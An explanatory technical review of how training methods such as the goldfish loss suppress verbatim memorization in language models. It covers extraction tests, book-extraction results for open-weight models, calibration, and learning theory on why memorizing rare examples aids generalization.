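# How suppressing verbatim memorization affects what language models generalize and believe

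## What counts as memorizing, generalizing and believing

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text after training on very large collections of documents. It learns mostly general things, such as grammar, facts and ways of arguing, but it also learns some exact wording. A model that can reproduce a private letter or a chapter of a novel creates privacy and copyright problems for whoever releases it, so researchers have developed training methods that keep models from repeating their training text word for word. Some methods leave part of the text out of the training objective (the goldfish loss skips a fixed fraction of it), and others penalize exact recall directly. These methods raise three separate questions, which people often group under the word "memorization": whether the model still learns the facts in the text, how sure it is of them, and whether it treats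 them as true.

### The training objective

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it outputs a probability for each token in its vocabulary to come next. To generate text, a program picks one token, appends it to the sequence and feeds the longer sequence back into the model. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token. Sampling picks one at random according to the probabilities, and top-k sampling limits the choice to the k most probable tokens.

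Training uses the same probabilities. The standard loss for a text of T tokens is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each actual token, given the tokens before it:

L = −(1/T) · Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), summed over t = 1, …, T

Suppose a model is trained on a sentence about an invented person: "Ilse Varga was born on 14 March 1962 in Szeged and spent her working life repairing church organs." After reading up to "in", the model gives "Szeged" (treated here as one token) a probability of 0.02, so that token adds −ln 0.02, or about 3.9, to the loss. An optimizer then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its outputs, to reduce the loss. If the sentence appears often enough in training, the probability may rise to 0.9, and the token then adds only about 0.1. The formula treats "repairing" the same way, although "mending" would have served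 as well. It doesn't distinguish the facts in a sentence from the phrasing, or take into account whether the sentence is true.

When many documents continue the same opening differently, the loss is lowest if the model's probabilities match the frequencies of the continuations. A passage that recurs unchanged continues the same way each time, so the loss is lowest if the model gives every token a probability close to one. The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so it falls quickly with length. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) calculate in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* that fifty tokens with a probability of 90% each have a combined probability of about 0.5%. A model can therefore give a long passage a substantial probability only if it gives almost every token a probability close to one.

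### Tests for verbatim memorization

Verbatim memorization is a model's ability to reproduce a long passage of its training text exactly or almost exactly. In the usual test, called extraction, a researcher splits a training passage into a prefix and a suffix, usually of 50 tokens each, prompts the model with the prefix, decodes greedily and checks whether the output matches the suffix token for token. According to Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, in *How much more extraction risk do we find*, the field tends not to accept shorter outputs as evidence. The sentence about Varga is too short to qualify by itself and would have to be part of a longer biography.

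Exact match is a strict criterion, since one changed comma makes it fail. ROUGE-L, a score developed to evaluate automatic summaries, is more lenient. It uses the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, with gaps allowed. Suppose the model continues "Ilse Varga was born on" with "14 March 1962 in Szeged and worked all her life repairing organs". Ten of those words appear in the same order in the original continuation, which has thirteen, so the score is 10/13, or 0.77. A common variant combines this figure with the matching share of the output, here 10/12, into a single score of 0.80. Both versions measure only wording. If the model had copied the sentence perfectly but changed Varga's birthplace to Vienna, it would have scored 12/13, higher than the loose version with the right town.

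Greedy decoding has a different weakness. It produces only one output, so the result can only be yes or no. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes et al., 2024) proposes computing the probability that the model would generate the exact suffix when sampling. This takes little compute, because a single pass over the whole passage gives the probability of every token. In the book study, Cooper and colleagues count a 50-token suffix as extracted if its probability is at least 0.1%, which still requires an average probability of about 87% per token.

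Near-verbatim extraction also counts outputs within a few token edits (insertions, deletions or substitutions) of the suffix. There are too many such outputs to list, so *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) gives a lower bound on their total probability. The method keeps only the twenty most probable partial continuations at each step, then adds up the probabilities of the finished ones within five edits of the suffix. One example uses a sentence from *The Great Gatsby* and Llama 1 13B, a Meta model with 13 billion parameters. The greedy output ended in an ellipsis instead of the book's full stop, so the standard test recorded a failure. The exact suffix had a probability of 14%, and the total with close variants was at least 71%.

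The same authors ran all four versions of the test on OLMo 2 32B, a model with public training data, using 10,000 Wikipedia passages from that data. The share of passages extracted was as follows:

| | Greedy decoding | Probabilistic (at least 0.1%) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.61% | 1.42% |
| Within five token edits | 1.62% | 2.57% |

The bottom row matters more than the top when evaluating a method that suppresses memorization. Cooper and colleagues found 1,289 passages of *The Great Gatsby* that the larger Llama 2 70B had no chance of producing exactly but readily produced with small changes, typically in the spacing around punctuation. A training method that only caused such changes would get a perfect suppression score on an exact-match test.

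### How much text open-weight models hold

A low average rate of memorization can hide extensive memorization of particular books. In the book study, Cooper and colleagues tested 14 open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection that several developers had trained on. They slid a 100-token window along each book, ten characters at a time, and computed the probability that the model would produce the second half of the window given the first. Llama 3.1 70B, which Meta released in 2024, had memorized about 0.6% of randomly chosen Books3 passages. For most of the 200 books, the passages extracted from Llama 3.1 70B covered less than 2% of the text. For *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, the extracted passages covered about 96.3% of the text when the required probability was 0.1%, and 43% when it was 50%.

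When prompted with "Mr. and Mrs. D", the first few tokens of the novel, and left to continue from its own output, the same model reproduced the whole 304-page book. The only other help it received was a chapter heading wherever it would otherwise have stopped. The output's similarity to the original was 0.992, on a scale where 1 means identical.

Popularity seems to account for part of the spread, since famous passages recur all over the web, but training choices matter too. Coverage of *The Alchemist* was about 49% in Llama 3.1 70B, compared with 4% in DeepSeek V1 67B and 6% in Qwen 2.5 72B, which are similar in size. Prompt length also matters. About 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* was extractable from Llama 3.1 70B with 50-token prefixes, and nearly 80% with 800-token prefixes. Another study of whole-book generation, *Memorization* (2025), compared Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 and found the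 strongest reproduction in Llama 3 70B. Both versions reproduced little of two books that Project Gutenberg had added after the training cutoff.

These models date from 2023 and 2024, and the measurement requires access to a model's probabilities. The figures therefore do not apply to today's leading closed models.

### Matches that are not memory, and memory that yields no match

An output that matches the training text is evidence of memorization only if the model was unlikely to produce it without having trained on that text, and some text is predictable enough to produce anyway. A search for exact copies will also miss text that appears in the training data only in altered forms.

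Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, showed both effects by retraining. They pretrained models of up to 2.8 billion parameters and collected 50-token passages whose second half the models completed word for word. They then deleted every exact copy of those passages from the data and trained new models from scratch, which still completed about 40% of the passages. When they deleted any stretch of text that shared as few as five consecutive tokens with a passage, the new models completed about 1%. They found near-duplicates in the data for every surviving passage they traced. The few passages that models still completed under the strictest filter were more often patterns that a model can continue without having seen them, such as counting in Roman numerals.

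Comparing a model's output on training text with its output on text it cannot have seen helps separate memorization from predictability. *Extractable Memorization from First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, July 2026) turned this comparison into a formal test. It ran the same extraction on 5,000 Wikipedia passages from OLMo 2's training data and 5,000 from entries dated after the training cutoff. With 10-token suffixes, OLMo 2 32B reproduced 7.54% of the training passages and 1.84% of the unseen ones. The second figure is the false-positive rate, so about a quarter of the apparent memorization was just predictability. With 50-token suffixes, the figures were 0.74% and 0.04%, and the 0.04% came from a single passage that turned out to have been in the training data.

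For probabilistic extraction, the researcher also has to set a threshold. They choose a tolerable rate of false positives, say 0.1%, rank the 5,000 unseen passages by probability and take the fifth highest as the threshold. A passage counts as memorized only if its probability is higher. The threshold was 0.95 for 10-token suffixes and about 0.000009 for 50-token ones, so a short match is weak evidence of memorization. The false-positive rate is guaranteed only if the unseen passages are of the same kind as the tested ones, and for many texts such passages are hard to find.

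Cooper and colleagues criticize the retraining study by Liu and colleagues for treating near-duplicates of training text as text that the model never saw. The criticism is fair to the study's title but applies less to its findings, because Liu and colleagues themselves attribute the surviving completions to near-duplicates and simple patterns.

The same comparison also shows that extraction tests can miss memorized text. For each book, the July 2026 study set its threshold using a book by the same author published after Llama 3.1's training cutoff. The model was so unlikely to produce this unseen prose word for word that the thresholds lay between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹. By that standard, Llama 3.1 70B had memorized 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but only 12.3% of the book was text that 100,000 attempts would have a 95% chance of reproducing exactly. A low extraction rate after an intervention is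 therefore weak evidence that the text is no longer stored in the weights.

### From wording to belief

A model that passes the strictest of these tests on the biography of Ilse Varga can recite the sentence but may be unable to do anything else with it.

Factual recall means answering a question correctly from the weights alone, in wording that differs from the training text, such as "Which town does the organ repairer Ilse Varga come from?" Her birthday is an atomic fact, which means it can't be derived from any rule, so a model that gives it reliably must have stored it. A correct birthplace is weaker evidence of storage, because the surname is Hungarian and Szeged is a fair guess. Such guesses are the factual counterpart of predictable text, and experimenters account for them in a similar way. They train a control model in the same way but without the passages under test, and count as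 recall only the first model's improvement over the control.

A model may also recognize a novel without having memorized its text verbatim. Zhang, Seminck and Amsili (2024) raise this possibility as an objection to a copyright test in which the model has to fill in a character's missing name.

Drawing a consequence requires more. To work out whether Varga was alive when astronauts first landed on the Moon, a model must combine 1962, 1969 and the idea of a lifetime. A model that guesses will get a yes-or-no question right about half the time, so a real test needs many questions. Drawing consequences is one form of generalization, which means doing well on inputs that the training text did not contain. Another form is predicting new biographies of other people better after training on Varga's and thousands of others. A training method could harm one of these abilities without harming the other.

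Finally, a user may object that she was born in Vienna. Some models will still answer Szeged, and others will apologize and change their answer to Vienna.

Belief, defined operationally, combines the last three abilities. A model believes a claim if it asserts the claim across different wordings, uses it in reasoning and maintains it when challenged. Experimenters check roughly these things after implanting a false claim by further training. Recitation is not part of the definition, and a model can reproduce a flat-earth pamphlet verbatim yet deny its claims when asked.

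The definition concerns only behaviour, so it can miss a belief or count something that isn't one. Developers train chat models on human approval, so a model may drop a claim when challenged and then use it again in the next conversation. A model instructed to play a character will keep defending that character's opinions under follow-up questions, and it passes all three checks for as long as it plays the part. The checks also miss latent knowledge, which is information that a model can use internally but does not report when asked. The definition doesn't specify how many rewordings or how much pushback is enough, so two experiments with different questions may disagree about whether the same model believes the same thing.

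### Calibration

A model can also be more or less sure of Varga's birthplace. Calibration is how closely a model's probabilities match how often it is right. If a model is well calibrated, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. The probability is implied when researchers calculate it from the probabilities the model assigns to the answer's tokens, and stated when the model writes "I'm 80% sure". The two can differ, so a result about one may not hold for the other.

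The usual summary is the expected calibration error. Researchers sort the answers into groups by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighting each group by its size:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|, summed over the groups b

Here N is the number of answers and n_b is the number in group b. Suppose a model answers 100 questions about birthplaces. It gives 60 answers with 90% confidence and gets 45 (75%) right, a gap of 0.15. It gives the other 40 with 60% confidence and gets 26 (65%) right, a gap of 0.05. The expected calibration error is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11.

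A model can have a low calibration error without knowing much. The model in the example got 71 answers right overall. If it had given every answer a confidence of 71%, its calibration error would have been zero, but its confidence would not have helped anyone tell right answers from wrong ones. Similarly, a training method could remove Varga's birthday from a model and leave its calibration unchanged, provided that the model's confidence about birthdays fell along with its accuracy. If its confidence stayed the same, the model would give wrong dates as confidently as if it had seen them in training.

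## How dropping tokens from the loss works and which facts it could remove

Token dropping leaves chosen tokens out of the training loss. The model still reads them but isn't trained to predict them. Hans, Wen and colleagues (2024) proposed the best-known version, the goldfish loss, in *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize! Mitigating Memorization in Generative LLMs*. They designed it to break up long recitations, and it picks tokens without regard to meaning. In the sentence about Ilse Varga, it may drop "and" or "Szeged".

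### One training step

The goldfish loss adds a mask to the standard formula:

L = −(1/|G|) · Σ Gₜ · log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), summed over t = 1, …, T

Gₜ is 1 if token t counts toward the loss and 0 if the mask drops it, and |G| is the number of tokens that count. The mask drops about one token in k, so k = 4 removes about a quarter of the tokens from the loss.

Suppose k = 4, each word is one token, and the mask drops "born", "Szeged", "her" and "church" from the sentence "Ilse Varga was born on 14 March 1962 in Szeged and spent her working life repairing church organs". The model processes the whole sentence, as in ordinary training, but the program averages the loss over the other fourteen tokens. "Szeged" adds nothing to the loss, however low a probability the model gave it, so nothing in this step directly raises its probability. The kept tokens after "Szeged" still count, and the model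 predicts them with "Szeged" in its context.

A training step that drops tokens takes as much computation as an ordinary one but computes the loss on fewer tokens. At k = 4, which drops one token in four, a developer who wants 20 billion supervised tokens has to process 26.7 billion.

There is no mask when the trained model generates text, so after "14 March 1962 in" it has to predict the town from whatever else it has learned. If it predicts the wrong town, every later prediction follows a context that never occurred in training, and the output usually diverges from the original.

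### How the guesses add up

Hans and colleagues illustrate the effect with a toy calculation. Suppose a model has memorized a passage so well that it gives each token a probability of p = 0.999. It then reproduces n tokens without error with probability pⁿ, which is 77.4% for 256 tokens. Now suppose it trained on the passage using the goldfish loss with k = 3, and that it gives each token in the dropped third a probability of q = 0.95 from its general knowledge of language. The probability of an exact copy falls to p^(2n/3) · q^(n/3), or 1.06%. Short strings, which include most facts, mostly survive. For a passage of 16 tokens, the probability is 98.4% with the standard loss and 75.3% with the goldfish loss.

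The value of q matters more when k is large. *Apertus* (2025), the report on a family of open Swiss models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, describes pretraining with k = 50. In the toy model, a 256-token passage would then contain about five dropped tokens, and the model would still copy it word for word 60% of the time with q = 0.95, but only 2.2% of the time with q = 0.5. The protection therefore comes mainly from dropped tokens that are hard to guess. Dropping "of" after "Department" has almost no effect, while dropping a name, a date or a number, which are also the tokens that carry facts, usually ends the recitation.

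### Static, random and hashed masks

The simplest mask is static and drops every kth token. Hans and colleagues show one for the opening of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* with k = 4. It drops "four" from "number four, Privet Drive", then "Drive", and later the middle of "Grunnings", the name of Mr. Dursley's firm. A static mask follows positions in the training sequence and ignores content, so if a second copy of the chapter starts one token later, the mask drops different words and the model still trains on "four".

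A random mask drops a new random set of tokens each time the model sees a passage. The chance that a given token never counts toward the loss is 1/k after one exposure but (1/k)ᴺ after N exposures, which is about 0.1% for k = 4 and N = 5. Over fifty repetitions with k = 4, each token counts 37 or 38 times on average. This is like ordinary training with a quarter fewer exposures, so the model eventually learns the whole passage.

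An experiment at OpenAI supports this. In *Surprise Masking*, Tyagi, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on coding chats containing invented private values, such as account IDs, each of which appeared in a hundred chats. They then gave the model roughly the first three quarters of each value and sampled 128 continuations. They approximately recovered 66% of the values after training without a mask, and between 66% and 80% after training with random masks.

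The goldfish loss itself uses a hashed mask. A hash function turns the h tokens before each token into a number between 0 and 1 that looks random but is always the same for the same h tokens. If the number is below 1/k, the mask drops the token that follows them from the loss. The mask therefore drops the same tokens each time a passage recurs, except near the start, where the hash also depends on the text before the passage.

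The context width h can't be too small. Hans and colleagues give the example of "the Los Angeles Department of Water and Power". With h = 7, the hash for "Power" depends only on the seven words before it. If that hash falls below 1/k, the model never trains on "Power" after those words, in any document. In general, the loss always leaves out the last token of a fixed 1/k of all strings of h + 1 tokens. Hans and colleagues chose h = 13 because strings that long seldom recur except in copies. Earlier developers had used shared strings of 13 tokens as a sign that test questions had leaked into the training data.

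### The odds for a single fact

We can work out what this means for one fact with a little more arithmetic. The following figures are not from Hans and colleagues, and are based on the assumption that the hash treats different contexts independently.

Consider a fact whose answer is one token, such as "Szeged" for Varga's birthplace. If the same h tokens precede "Szeged" in every mention, there is a 1/k probability that the model is never trained to predict it, however often the text repeats. If it appears in m distinct contexts, the mask must drop it in all of them for this to happen, which has probability (1/k)ᵐ.

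| | One context | Two contexts | Three contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| k = 4 | 25% | 6.3% | 1.6% |
| k = 50 | 2% | 0.04% | 0.0008% |

Wording a fact in different ways makes it less likely to be dropped from the loss everywhere it appears, but repeating the same wording doesn't. At k = 4, a birthplace that a thousand websites copy from one press release is four times as likely to be dropped everywhere as one that two journalists mention once each in their own words. Well-known facts appear in so many wordings that the risk is negligible. The facts at risk have a single standard wording, such as a serial number, an entry in a company register, or the birthday of a minor figure whose biographies all derive from one source.

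The more tokens an answer has, the more likely it is that at least one is dropped from the loss. Varga's birthday, "14 March 1962", takes three tokens in this example. With one wording, the chance that at least one of them is dropped is 58% for k = 4 and 6% for k = 50. If only "March" were dropped, the model would learn the day and the year but not the month.

The number of distinct contexts depends on h. Nine words precede "Szeged" in the example sentence. With h = 13, the window also includes the last four words of the preceding text, so the same sentence under a hundred different headlines may count as a hundred contexts. With h = 7, the window is "was born on 14 March 1962 in", and all hundred copies count as one context. That window leaves out Varga's name, so dropping "Szeged" from the loss also drops the birthplace of anyone else born that day whose biography uses the same phrase.

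### Why an unsupervised answer need not be a lost fact

These are probabilities that the answer never counts in the loss. The probability that the model doesn't know the answer may be lower, because the model can learn it in other ways.

A model can still learn from a token dropped from the loss when it predicts the tokens that follow. In *Decoupling Token Roles in Autoregressive Pretraining*, Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026) distinguish a token's role as a target, which the model learns to predict, from its role as context, which the model learns to use. Dropping a token from the loss removes only the target role. They trained models on text in which about 10% of the tokens had been replaced with plausible wrong ones, and the models became worse at predicting clean text. Dropping exactly those wrong tokens from the loss repaired none of the damage, partly because it also removed a tenth of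 all training targets. Marking them as unreliable in the input, while keeping them in the loss, repaired about 40%. The models had evidently learned from reading the wrong tokens as well as from predicting them.

Correct tokens presumably work the same way. If Varga's biography goes on to describe the cathedral where she learned her trade, the model trains on that description with "Szeged" in its context, and may later infer the town from the cathedral. *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data* (Wang, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025) partly supports this. Models that trained on documents about invented entities, without being trained to produce the entities' names, answered questions about the entities accurately and still avoided the names. But the names identified what the questions were about and were not the answers. The experiment shows that a model can attach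 facts to a token it doesn't learn to produce, which is easier than giving an answer it was never trained to produce.

A model can also infer a dropped token from other information, such as by predicting the town from Varga's surname or working out a person's year of birth from the date of their eightieth birthday. The model may also have learned the token earlier, if the developer applies the mask only to a later stage of training. *Democratizing AI* (2025) reports that a model with 405 billion parameters memorized slightly more than expected under the goldfish loss, and suggests that it had already learned the dropped tokens from earlier training on Wikipedia.

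All these ways depend on the mask leaving most of the surrounding text in the loss. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, instead used a classifier to find medical tokens throughout the pretraining data and dropped them all. Models of 1.8 billion parameters then scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions, while their results in other sciences held up. A mask that covers almost every mention of a subject and the medical text around it does remove the knowledge.

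Even then, models seem to learn something from the masked tokens. Rathi and Radford compared this mask with a stricter method that also replaced the medical tokens in the input with a placeholder. They then fine-tuned both kinds of model on medical text. The models that had been able to read the medical tokens needed roughly a quarter as much data as the others to catch up with an unfiltered model.

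### Why near-copies escape the mask

The formula (1/k)ᵐ applies to every token in a passage, whether or not it carries a fact, so it also gives the share of a passage that the mask drops from all m versions. Suppose a 500-token passage has several versions that differ just enough that they share no window of h tokens. At k = 4, the mask drops about 125 tokens from one version, but it drops only about 31 of the same tokens from two versions, 8 from three, and on average half a token from five. At k = 50, it drops about ten tokens from one version, and a second version exposes practically all of them.

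Changing one token alters the hash at each of the next h positions, so the mask can drop different tokens in two near-copies of a text. With a larger h, the mask can differ at more positions, which keeps common phrases and facts learnable but also lets the model learn dropped tokens from more near-copies. The mask can't distinguish a second account of Varga's life, which helps the model learn where she was born, from a reformatted copy of the first, which helps it recite the text.

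The developers of Apertus ran into this problem with a context width of 50. To test for memorization, they inserted 10,672 passages from Project Gutenberg into the training data. The models closely reproduced 22 of them, all from famous works that also appear all over the web, including the Bible, Shakespeare's plays and the US Constitution. The inserted passages had a line break about every 21.5 tokens, and web copies often break lines elsewhere. A window of 50 tokens always contains at least two of those breaks, so it will rarely match the same stretch of a web copy. If the web copy had no line breaks within paragraphs, a window of 13 tokens would match about 40% of the time. Differences in how the tokenizer splits words also prevented matches.

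Hans and colleagues had warned of such leaks and recommended normalizing text before hashing, so that invisible differences such as soft hyphens don't change the mask. Normalization that also ignored line breaks would have helped here. It would not help with copies whose words have been changed, and models do combine what they learn from such copies. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) tested this by inserting altered copies of a passage into training data and checking how well an attacker could tell that the model had seen the original. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is certainty, the attacker scored 0.90 after ten exact copies and 0.87 after ten copies with four tokens replaced. With about a third of the tokens replaced, the score was 0.68, still above the 0.59 for a single exact copy. Near-duplicates also contributed to the completions that survived in the retraining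 study by Liu and colleagues, so the problem affects texts other than scripture and Shakespeare.

### Choosing tokens on purpose

Other methods drop tokens because of what they contain. The best-known early example, *Rho-1* (Lin, Gou and colleagues, 2024), was meant to improve learning. It tracked the loss of individual tokens while a small model trained on mathematical web pages. The loss fell notably for only 26% of tokens. It was low from the start for 51%, stayed high throughout for 11%, and rose for 12%.

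Lin and colleagues concluded that much of the training was wasted, so they dropped some tokens from the loss. They first trained a reference model on a small, high-quality collection. They then calculated each token's excess loss, which is the loss of the model in training minus the loss of the reference model. A high excess loss means that the token is learnable but not yet learned. Only the 60% or 70% of tokens with the highest excess loss in each batch counted toward the training loss. Compared with further training on every token, this raised average accuracy on nine mathematical benchmarks by 16.5 percentage points for a model with 1.1 billion parameters and by 10.4 points for one with 7 billion.

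The goldfish loss must drop the same token each time a passage repeats, whereas Rho-1 ranks tokens again in each batch and can bring a token back. Rho-1 may still make atomic facts harder to learn. If neither the model being trained nor the reference model has learned when Varga was born, both give her birth date a low probability. The excess loss, which is the difference between their losses, is then near zero, and Rho-1 doesn't prioritize the date. Lin and colleagues tested Rho-1 on mathematics, code and general benchmarks, which would barely show whether such facts were missing.

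*ESLM* (2025) continues earlier work on selecting tokens to make pretraining more efficient. *Token-level Data Selection for Safe LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) drops tokens that make a model less safe. It criticizes a cruder rule that always drops the first five tokens of a response, because those tokens often contain the answer.

In *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025) inserted database lookups into Wikipedia text. They deliberately left the retrieved names, dates and places out of the loss so that the model would learn to look them up instead of storing them. With the database attached, a model of 382 million parameters scored 31.9% for the share of correct claims in the biographies it wrote, after a penalty for short answers. An ordinary model of the same size, trained on the same text, scored 14.0%.

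Surprise masking, the method Tyagi and colleagues set out to test, also relies on a reference model. It drops short spans from the loss when a public model assigns them low probability, on the theory that private information will be improbable to a model that has never seen it. At its strongest setting, it cut the recovery of private values in the fine-tuning experiment from 66% to 2%. A stranger's birthday is just as hard to predict when it is public and harmless, so the same rule would probably drop many atomic facts that a developer wants the model to learn. Tyagi and colleagues measured usefulness by performance on code, where few such facts matter.

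## What theory says about memorization, generalization and false claims

When a training method drops a token from the loss, the model no longer has to fit that token, and sometimes nothing else in the data helps predict it. Theorists have worked out what a learner loses by leaving such examples unfitted, how much a network can store, and how often a model with gaps in its knowledge must make false statements. None of them studied token dropping, and their theorems describe idealized learners under assumptions that real text only partly meets.

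### Why rare examples need memorizing

Neural networks that classify images and text routinely fit 95% to 100% of their training labels, even where their accuracy on new data is only 50% to 80%, and they still beat the alternatives. Textbook learning theory doesn't predict this. It treats memorization as the opposite of generalization, and predicts that a learner that fits every oddity in its data, including mislabeled examples, will do worse on new data than one that ignores them. Feldman (2019) proposed an explanation, now known as the long-tail theory, in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*

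Suppose a learner has to tell photographs of birds from photographs of planes. The birds fall into many subpopulations, such as one species in a certain pose and light. A few subpopulations are common and a great many are rare, so in a dataset of n photographs many of them appear exactly once. If nothing else in the data resembles such a photograph, the learner can get its label right only by storing it. The stored label will probably help with later photographs if the subpopulation makes up about one in n of all photographs, but it is useless if the subpopulation is a thousand times rarer. The learner can't tell from a single photograph how rare its subpopulation is, so it has to store the useless labels to get the useful ones.

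Feldman's theorem puts a price on each label that the trained model gets wrong:

expected error ≥ lowest achievable error + Σ τ_ℓ · m_ℓ, summed over ℓ = 1, …, n

Here m_ℓ is the number of subpopulations that appear ℓ times in the training data and that the model mislabels. The weight τ_ℓ is the expected share of new data that comes from a subpopulation seen ℓ times.

Feldman gives an example in which subpopulation frequencies follow Zipf's law, so the i-th most common subpopulation has a frequency proportional to 1/i. With 50,000 subpopulations and 50,000 training examples, τ₁ is about 0.47/n, and about 17% of the examples are the only one from their subpopulation. A learner that stores none of these examples' labels has to guess, and with ten classes it guesses wrong nine times in ten. This adds about 0.17 × 0.47 × 0.9, or 7 percentage points, to the 15% error that no learner can avoid.

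The theorem holds for every learning algorithm, but it assumes a simple model of the data. Each subpopulation gets its frequency at random and independently of its label, and the basic version has no labeling errors. With labeling errors, the argument covers only subpopulations seen once, and the extra error from not memorizing shrinks as the learner becomes less confident in the label it saw. This extra error is close to zero if few subpopulations have a frequency near 1/n, so the theorem is informative only for long-tailed data.

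In this theory, memorizing means storing a label, which is much less than storing a text. Feldman measures memorization as the probability that the model labels an example correctly after training on it, minus the probability that it does so after training without it. For a language model, the context can correspond to the photograph and the next token to the label. If a mask kept the model from fitting a random quarter of the contexts that occur only once, the model would then lose a quarter of the 7 points. It could lose more under the hashed mask of the goldfish loss, because that mask skips the same contexts however often they recur. The model can still learn common facts because they also appear in other contexts, a possibility Feldman's basic model leaves out.

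### Evidence from images

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested the theory on standard image datasets. They trained thousands of networks on random 70% subsets and, for every example, compared the networks trained with it to those trained without it. Retraining after removing each example individually would have taken millions of runs. On ImageNet, about 32% of the training examples had a memorization score of at least 0.3. Removing all of them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 points, compared with 2.6 points for removing the same number of random examples.

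Feldman and Zhang also searched for pairs in which a memorized training image raised accuracy on a particular test image. On CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, they found 1,015 such pairs involving 888 test images, or 8.9% of the test set. Of these test images, 774 depended strongly on a single training image. When they removed the training images in these pairs, accuracy on the affected test images fell from 72.1% to 45.4%, which accounted for nearly all of the 2.5-point drop in overall accuracy.

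The pattern fits the theory well, with two reservations. The strongest pairs were mostly near-duplicates, such as several photographs from one session, although more than 80% of the pairs were weaker than that. Removing an image takes away everything a network could have learned from it, whereas a method that keeps the example and only stops the model from reciting it may do less harm. Feldman and Zhang conclude that any technique that limits memorization will do the most harm to under-represented subpopulations. For a language model, those would include people about whom little text exists, such as Ilse Varga.

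### Storing whole examples, noise included

Brown, Bun and colleagues (2020), in *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?*, proved that some tasks force a learner to store nearly everything in its one-off examples, not just their labels. One such task is a simplified form of next-word prediction. There are many sources, each with its own reference string of d random bits. Each training example names a source and gives the beginning of its string, cut off at a random point, with a few bits randomly flipped. At test time, the model receives the name of a source and another noisy beginning of its string, and must predict the next bit.

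Suppose the training data contain only one example from a source. The test may ask for any bit of it, so an accurate learner has to keep them all, though each test uses only one. For a version without noise, Brown and colleagues show that a learner whose error is within ε of the best possible must store at least this many bits about the example:

(d + 1)/2 · (1 − h(2ε)), where h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

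The first factor is the average length of an example. At ε = 1%, the second factor is 0.86, so the learner has to keep 86% of what it read. Because of the noise, it can't tell flipped bits from true ones and has to keep both. Keeping the flipped bits is excess memorization, because even someone who already knew every reference string could learn from the model which bits had flipped in its training data.

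The proofs assume that the sources are independent, so that nothing learned about one helps with another. Brown and colleagues call this a significant simplification for natural language. They expect weaker results to hold without this assumption if the learner can't tell the useful parts of an example from the rest. The theorem also requires many sources with only one example each, and with enough data no such sources remain. Feldman, Kornowski and Lyu (2025), in *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities*, have since studied how the need for memorization depends on the amount of data. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, says it is unclear whether results of this kind extend to more typical datasets.

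This theorem is the closest the theory comes to verbatim memorization, but it concerns the information in a model, not what a prompt can extract. Brown and colleagues did recover over 97% of the bits of one-off examples from simple classifiers trained on synthetic data for a related task. If the theorem applied to biographies, a method that truly removed their wording would make the model worse at predicting text. Part of that loss would be the ability to predict the removed wording, which few users would miss.

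### Combining facts seen once

A rare example can also help a model answer questions unlike anything in the training data. Suppose one text gives the year Varga was born and another gives the year a cathedral installed its organ. A model that has stored both facts can work out how old she was when the organ was installed, though neither text contains the answer.

Zhou, Ma and Ge (2025) proved a version of this for linear models in *Memorizing Long-Tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition*. Each training example contains a few of a very large number of features, and the correct answer is a weighted sum of the features it contains. Some features are common, and many appear once or never. Most examples contain at most one rare feature, so a model that has learned the common ones can attribute the rest of the answer to the rare one. They show that a model that fits its training data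 in the simplest way recovers almost every feature it has seen, so it also predicts well when several rare features appear together for the first time. If the training answers contain random noise of variance σ², a test example that combines t features seen once each has an expected squared error of at most about tσ².

The theorem assumes that features occur independently and that there are far more features than examples. A linear model also combines features automatically, because it only adds them up. Zhou and colleagues therefore also trained neural networks to add three handwritten digits, and included characters from other alphabets that each appeared once. Networks that processed each image separately before adding could handle new sums with two of these characters if they had memorized the training data. Networks did significantly worse if a strong penalty on large weights had kept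 them from memorizing or if they processed the three images as one, so memorizing rare examples helped only networks that could also combine them.

### How much a model can hold

The storage that these arguments call for has to fit into the weights. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured how much fits by treating a model as a compression program. A text to which a model gives probability p can be encoded with its help in −log₂ p bits, so a model that has memorized a text needs few bits for it. To separate memorization from general skill, they bring in a reference model, usually a larger one with much more training data:

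unintended memorization of x = −log₂ p_ref(x) + log₂ max{p_ref(x), p_model(x)}

If the reference model needs 200 bits to encode Varga's biography and the model under test needs 60, the model under test has memorized 140 bits. Whatever the reference model predicts equally well counts as generalization.

Morris and colleagues estimated total memorization capacity by training small models, with 100,000 to 20 million parameters, on random strings, which contain nothing general to learn. The amount memorized grew with the dataset and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the numerical precision of the weights raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits. These figures are lower bounds, since the models might store more with better training. Capacity estimates also depend on the task. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) followed a similar procedure with random labels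 instead of random strings and obtained 0.78 bits per parameter.

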